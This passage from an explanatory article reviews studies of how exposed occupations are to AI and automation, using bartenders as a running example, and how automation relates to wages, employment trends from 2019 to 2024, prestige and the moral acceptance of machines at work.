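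Automation can also affect pay. Schaal cites a study in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that one more industrial robot per thousand workers lowered wages in an area by 0.42 per cent. Some exposed jobs may be badly paid partly because machines have already taken over some of the work.

### Better-paid work now looks more exposed

Frey and Osborne found a strong negative relationship between wages and the probability of computerisation. They expected computers to take over mainly low-skill, low-wage work, and advised workers to acquire creative and social skills.

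Scores based on language models show the opposite pattern. Anthropic compared the most exposed quarter of workers with those who had zero exposure, using survey data from the three months before ChatGPT's release. The exposed group earned 47 per cent more on average, and 17.4 per cent of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5 per cent of the unexposed group.

Schaal tried to build a score that would not go out of date with each new model. Three language models rated more than 19,000 tasks on four features that should make work easier or harder for AI in general. These included how much training data exists and tacit knowledge, the know-how that people can't easily put into words. The score also rises with wages. It has a correlation of 0.72 with Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but it is negatively correlated with Frey and Osborne's probabilities.

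That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because language models helped produce both of the newer scores and may share misconceptions. In Schaal's study, one of the three models rated nearly every job with "technician" in its title as highly exposed, including jobs in pharmacies and forests. Pharmacy technicians ended up among the five most exposed occupations.

Whether AI replaces or assists workers may matter more for their pay than how much it is used. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns matched conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks, gave more weight to tasks that workers do often, and linked the results to pay in the 2024 Current Population Survey, a large government household survey. They allowed for differences in education, age, industry and job content. A 1 per cent increase in exposure went with 0.5 per cent higher hourly wages. When they separated the two types of use, a 1 per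 cent increase in uses that replace a person's work went with 2.3 per cent lower wages, and the same increase in uses that assist a person went with 2.5 per cent higher wages.

Both effects are so large that they are hard to believe. Taken literally, the first figure means that a job with twice the exposure pays 41 per cent more, though Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns call this effect minor. The second would mean that doubling the uses that replace work, with no change in those that assist it, is associated with 80 per cent lower wages.

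In most occupations, the two types of use, assistance and replacement, are about equally common, so the opposite signs depend heavily on the jobs where one is more common. Simple averages show the same pattern. Pay averaged $55 an hour in the ten occupations where assistance exceeded replacement by the most, $33 in the ten where replacement exceeded assistance by the most, and $37.62 across all workers.

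Even if the signs are right, they don't show that AI raised or lowered anybody's pay. Well-paid work may be harder to delegate in full, in which case the difference in pay would have existed before Claude did. A software developer, for example, might ask Claude for help with a difficult program and then check the answer, while somebody with a more routine job can delegate the whole task.

Bartenders earn a mean of $19.61 an hour, less than either group of ten. The study had almost no chatbot use to classify for bartenders, so it can't show whether AI would be more likely to assist or replace them.

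### Jobs and wages from 2019 to 2024

Broady and colleagues checked whether exposed occupations had shrunk. They took the occupations with the highest and lowest Copilot scores, matched 70 of them to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, and compared federal figures on jobs and wages for 2019 and 2024. The first two rows of the table show the change in employment for the whole group, and the last three show the average change per occupation.

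| Group | Occupations | Change in employment | Change in wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Copilot scores | 38 | +4% | +22% |
| Lowest Copilot scores | 35 | −1% | +25% |
| High risk (Frey and Osborne) | 36 | −3% | +26% |
| Moderate risk | 18 | −6% | +21% |
| Low risk | 16 | +8% | +22% |

Frey and Osborne's older score was better at identifying jobs that shrank. Employment fell by 51 per cent among telemarketers and 47 per cent among switchboard operators, both of which had scored above 0.95, while employment grew in the occupations most exposed to chatbots.

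But a few unusual occupations have a large effect on the averages. The number of fashion and other models rose by 131 per cent, and they count as much in the high-risk average as any other occupation. Without them, employment in the high-risk group fell by about 6 per cent, the same as in the moderate-risk group, and wages rose by 23 per cent rather than 26. The wage figures aren't adjusted for inflation. Consumer prices rose by about as much over the same years, so workers in some of the groups could buy no more in 2024 than in 2019.

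The timing makes it hard to attribute the employment changes to chatbots. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, more than halfway through the period, and the Copilot conversations come from 2024. Most of the growth in the high-scoring occupations came before many firms could have reorganized work around chatbots. Employment in those occupations fell slightly in 2024, but one year is too short to establish a trend.

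The pandemic had a much more obvious effect. Employment fell by 9.5 per cent in 2020 in the occupations with the lowest Copilot scores, compared with 4.2 per cent in those with the highest. Anthropic found a similar pattern in unemployment, which rose much more among workers with no exposure to AI, who more often have to work in person. This group includes bartenders, whose workplaces were ordered to close.

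The 70 occupations exclude bartenders but include two groups of their colleagues. The number of restaurant and lounge hosts rose by 1 per cent and their wages by 33 per cent. The number of dishwashers fell by 8 per cent while their wages rose by 36 per cent. Either a shortage of people willing to wash dishes or better dishwashing machines could produce that combination. Broady and colleagues say that their findings do not prove that AI or automation caused any of the changes. National totals can also hide jobs lost in particular workplaces, as with waiters and tablets.

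Another reason for caution comes from an earlier score that Anthropic mentions, a well-known attempt to identify jobs that firms could move abroad. It classed about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable, but ten years later most of them had grown at a healthy rate. Anthropic's own measure has a slight relationship with official forecasts. For every 10 points of exposure, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 0.6 percentage points less growth over a decade. On that basis, projected growth for bartenders, at zero exposure, and programmers, at 75 per cent, would differ by only 4.5 percentage points.

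### Are prestigious jobs more exposed?

Occupational prestige is the social standing that people give an occupation, measured by survey ratings. The best test of whether it predicts exposure would compare each occupation's prestige rating with its exposure score. The exposure studies described here use pay and education instead. These often accompany prestige, but a member of the clergy, for example, may have higher standing than a better-paid salesperson.

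Some pairs of occupations suggest that prestige is a poor guide to exposure to software. Telemarketers have a Copilot score of 0.40 and mathematicians 0.39, while dishwashers and prosthodontists, the dentists who fit crowns and false teeth, both score 0.02. Few people would give both jobs in either pair the same standing, but telemarketers and mathematicians both work mainly with words and symbols, and dishwashers and prosthodontists both work mainly with their hands.

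Frey and Osborne's probabilities of automation track job status much more closely than the Copilot scores do, with telemarketers at 0.99 and mathematicians at 0.05. The Copilot scores suggest that high status protected jobs only while machines were bad at high-status work, a limit that someone looking only at Frey and Osborne's figures might miss.

### Does a machine lower a job's standing?

Automation might also change how people regard an occupation. Customers who saw a robot mixing drinks might think less of the bartender's skill, or have more respect for a bartender who ran the bar while the machine poured.

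In *AI and the Future of Work*, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 62 university students in China. The students rated ten occupations, along with the one they expected to enter, first without AI and then with AI doing 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the work. Five of the ten were complex jobs, such as lawyer and translator, and the rest were more routine, such as bank teller and tour guide.

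The social status of the complex jobs fell as AI did more of the work. The routine jobs started about 2.5 points lower on a ten-point scale, so they had less status to lose. Their status was about the same whether AI did half the work or none, and fell only when it did three-quarters. Expected pay in the complex jobs rose when AI did a quarter of the work, then fell back as it did more. The students apparently thought that a little AI would make a lawyer more productive, but that a lot would make the lawyer less necessary. Most of the changes were small, around 15 per cent.

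In a separate experiment, the same students imagined themselves in a job with either a 5 or a 50 per cent chance of being laid off within a year. The higher risk made them feel more threatened, but they did not rate the job's status any lower. Rank within the organization and personal ability affected their status ratings far more.

If bartending followed the same pattern as the routine jobs, it would keep its prestige even if a machine did half the work. But the ten occupations the students rated all involve mental work, and none involves making something in front of a customer. A craft that people can watch might lose more prestige when a machine takes it over. Students may also judge a lawyer's prestige differently from people who hire one. Each student rated the same jobs at every level of AI, which may have prompted them to change their answers from one level to the next.

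If bartending had lower standing, fewer people might want the job and bars might have to pay more to recruit them. That would make a machine more attractive to owners, even if customers didn't care about the job's standing. If a host's role carried more respect than a bartender's, bars might be able to recruit hosts more easily and for less pay, which would make a machine less attractive.

### Does status make a machine more acceptable?

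Schenk, Müller and Keiser (2024), in *Social Status and the Moral Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave 578 German speakers short descriptions of a person, an AI or a simple computer program diagnosing cancer, recruiting staff or checking facts for a newspaper. The descriptions also varied in whether the employer was near the top or the bottom of a ranking, and in whether the work was accurate, unbiased and explained. Participants rated how morally acceptable it was to use that person or machine, on a scale from 1 to 7.

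A person scored 1.17 points higher than an AI doing the same work equally well. A bad outcome, such as a wrong diagnosis, had a slightly smaller effect, lowering scores by 1.10 points. Participants did not distinguish significantly between an AI and a simple program, so a bar owner is unlikely to win people over by describing a drinks machine as less intelligent.

The employer's status had a much smaller effect. Working for a top-ranked organization added 0.20 points for an AI and 0.22 for a person. A robot bartender might therefore get slightly more approval at a famous cocktail bar than at one with a poor reputation, but so would a human bartender, and the gap between them would stay about the same.

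The gap depended on the task. Participants found an AI less acceptable for diagnosing cancer than for checking facts, but found a person more acceptable for diagnosing cancer. If the same pattern holds in bars, people might object more to a machine that decides whether a customer is too drunk to serve than to one that pours beer. However, Schenk and colleagues did not study anything like a bar, and their participants knew that no human was supervising the machine.

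The experiment varied the prestige of the employer, not the occupation. Friis and Riley's survey is slightly more relevant, since the jobs Americans most wanted to keep human tended to be better paid. Bartenders can't assume the same sympathy, but moral approval is also a poor measure of what people will pay.

The customer's social class may matter too. Liu and colleagues cite research in which people of higher social class accepted AI more readily in services such as dentistry than in services they buy for the experience. If that holds for bars, the richest customers would be among the most reluctant to give up a human bartender. This would fit Ozimek's observation that expensive restaurants are less likely to ask diners to order by tablet.

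### What low pay does for a bartender

Low pay gives bartenders some protection because it reduces what an owner saves by automating. A robot that does half the job saves 94 cents an hour when the bartender costs $25 an hour. If the bartender cost $50, the robot would save $13.44. The protection shrinks if the machine gets cheaper. At half its present cost, the same robot would save $6.72 an hour even with the bartender at $25. Tips also reduce the owner's saving if drink prices can't rise.

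Bartending's modest prestige is less useful for predicting its exposure to automation. It doesn't stop a machine from pouring a drink, and there is no good evidence that customers value a bartender's company less because the occupation ranks below law or medicine.

Both facts also describe the occupation as a whole, but owners choose machines for particular bars. At the Encore casino, dispensers replaced service bartenders who had the same exposure score and prestige rating as the public bartenders who stayed.
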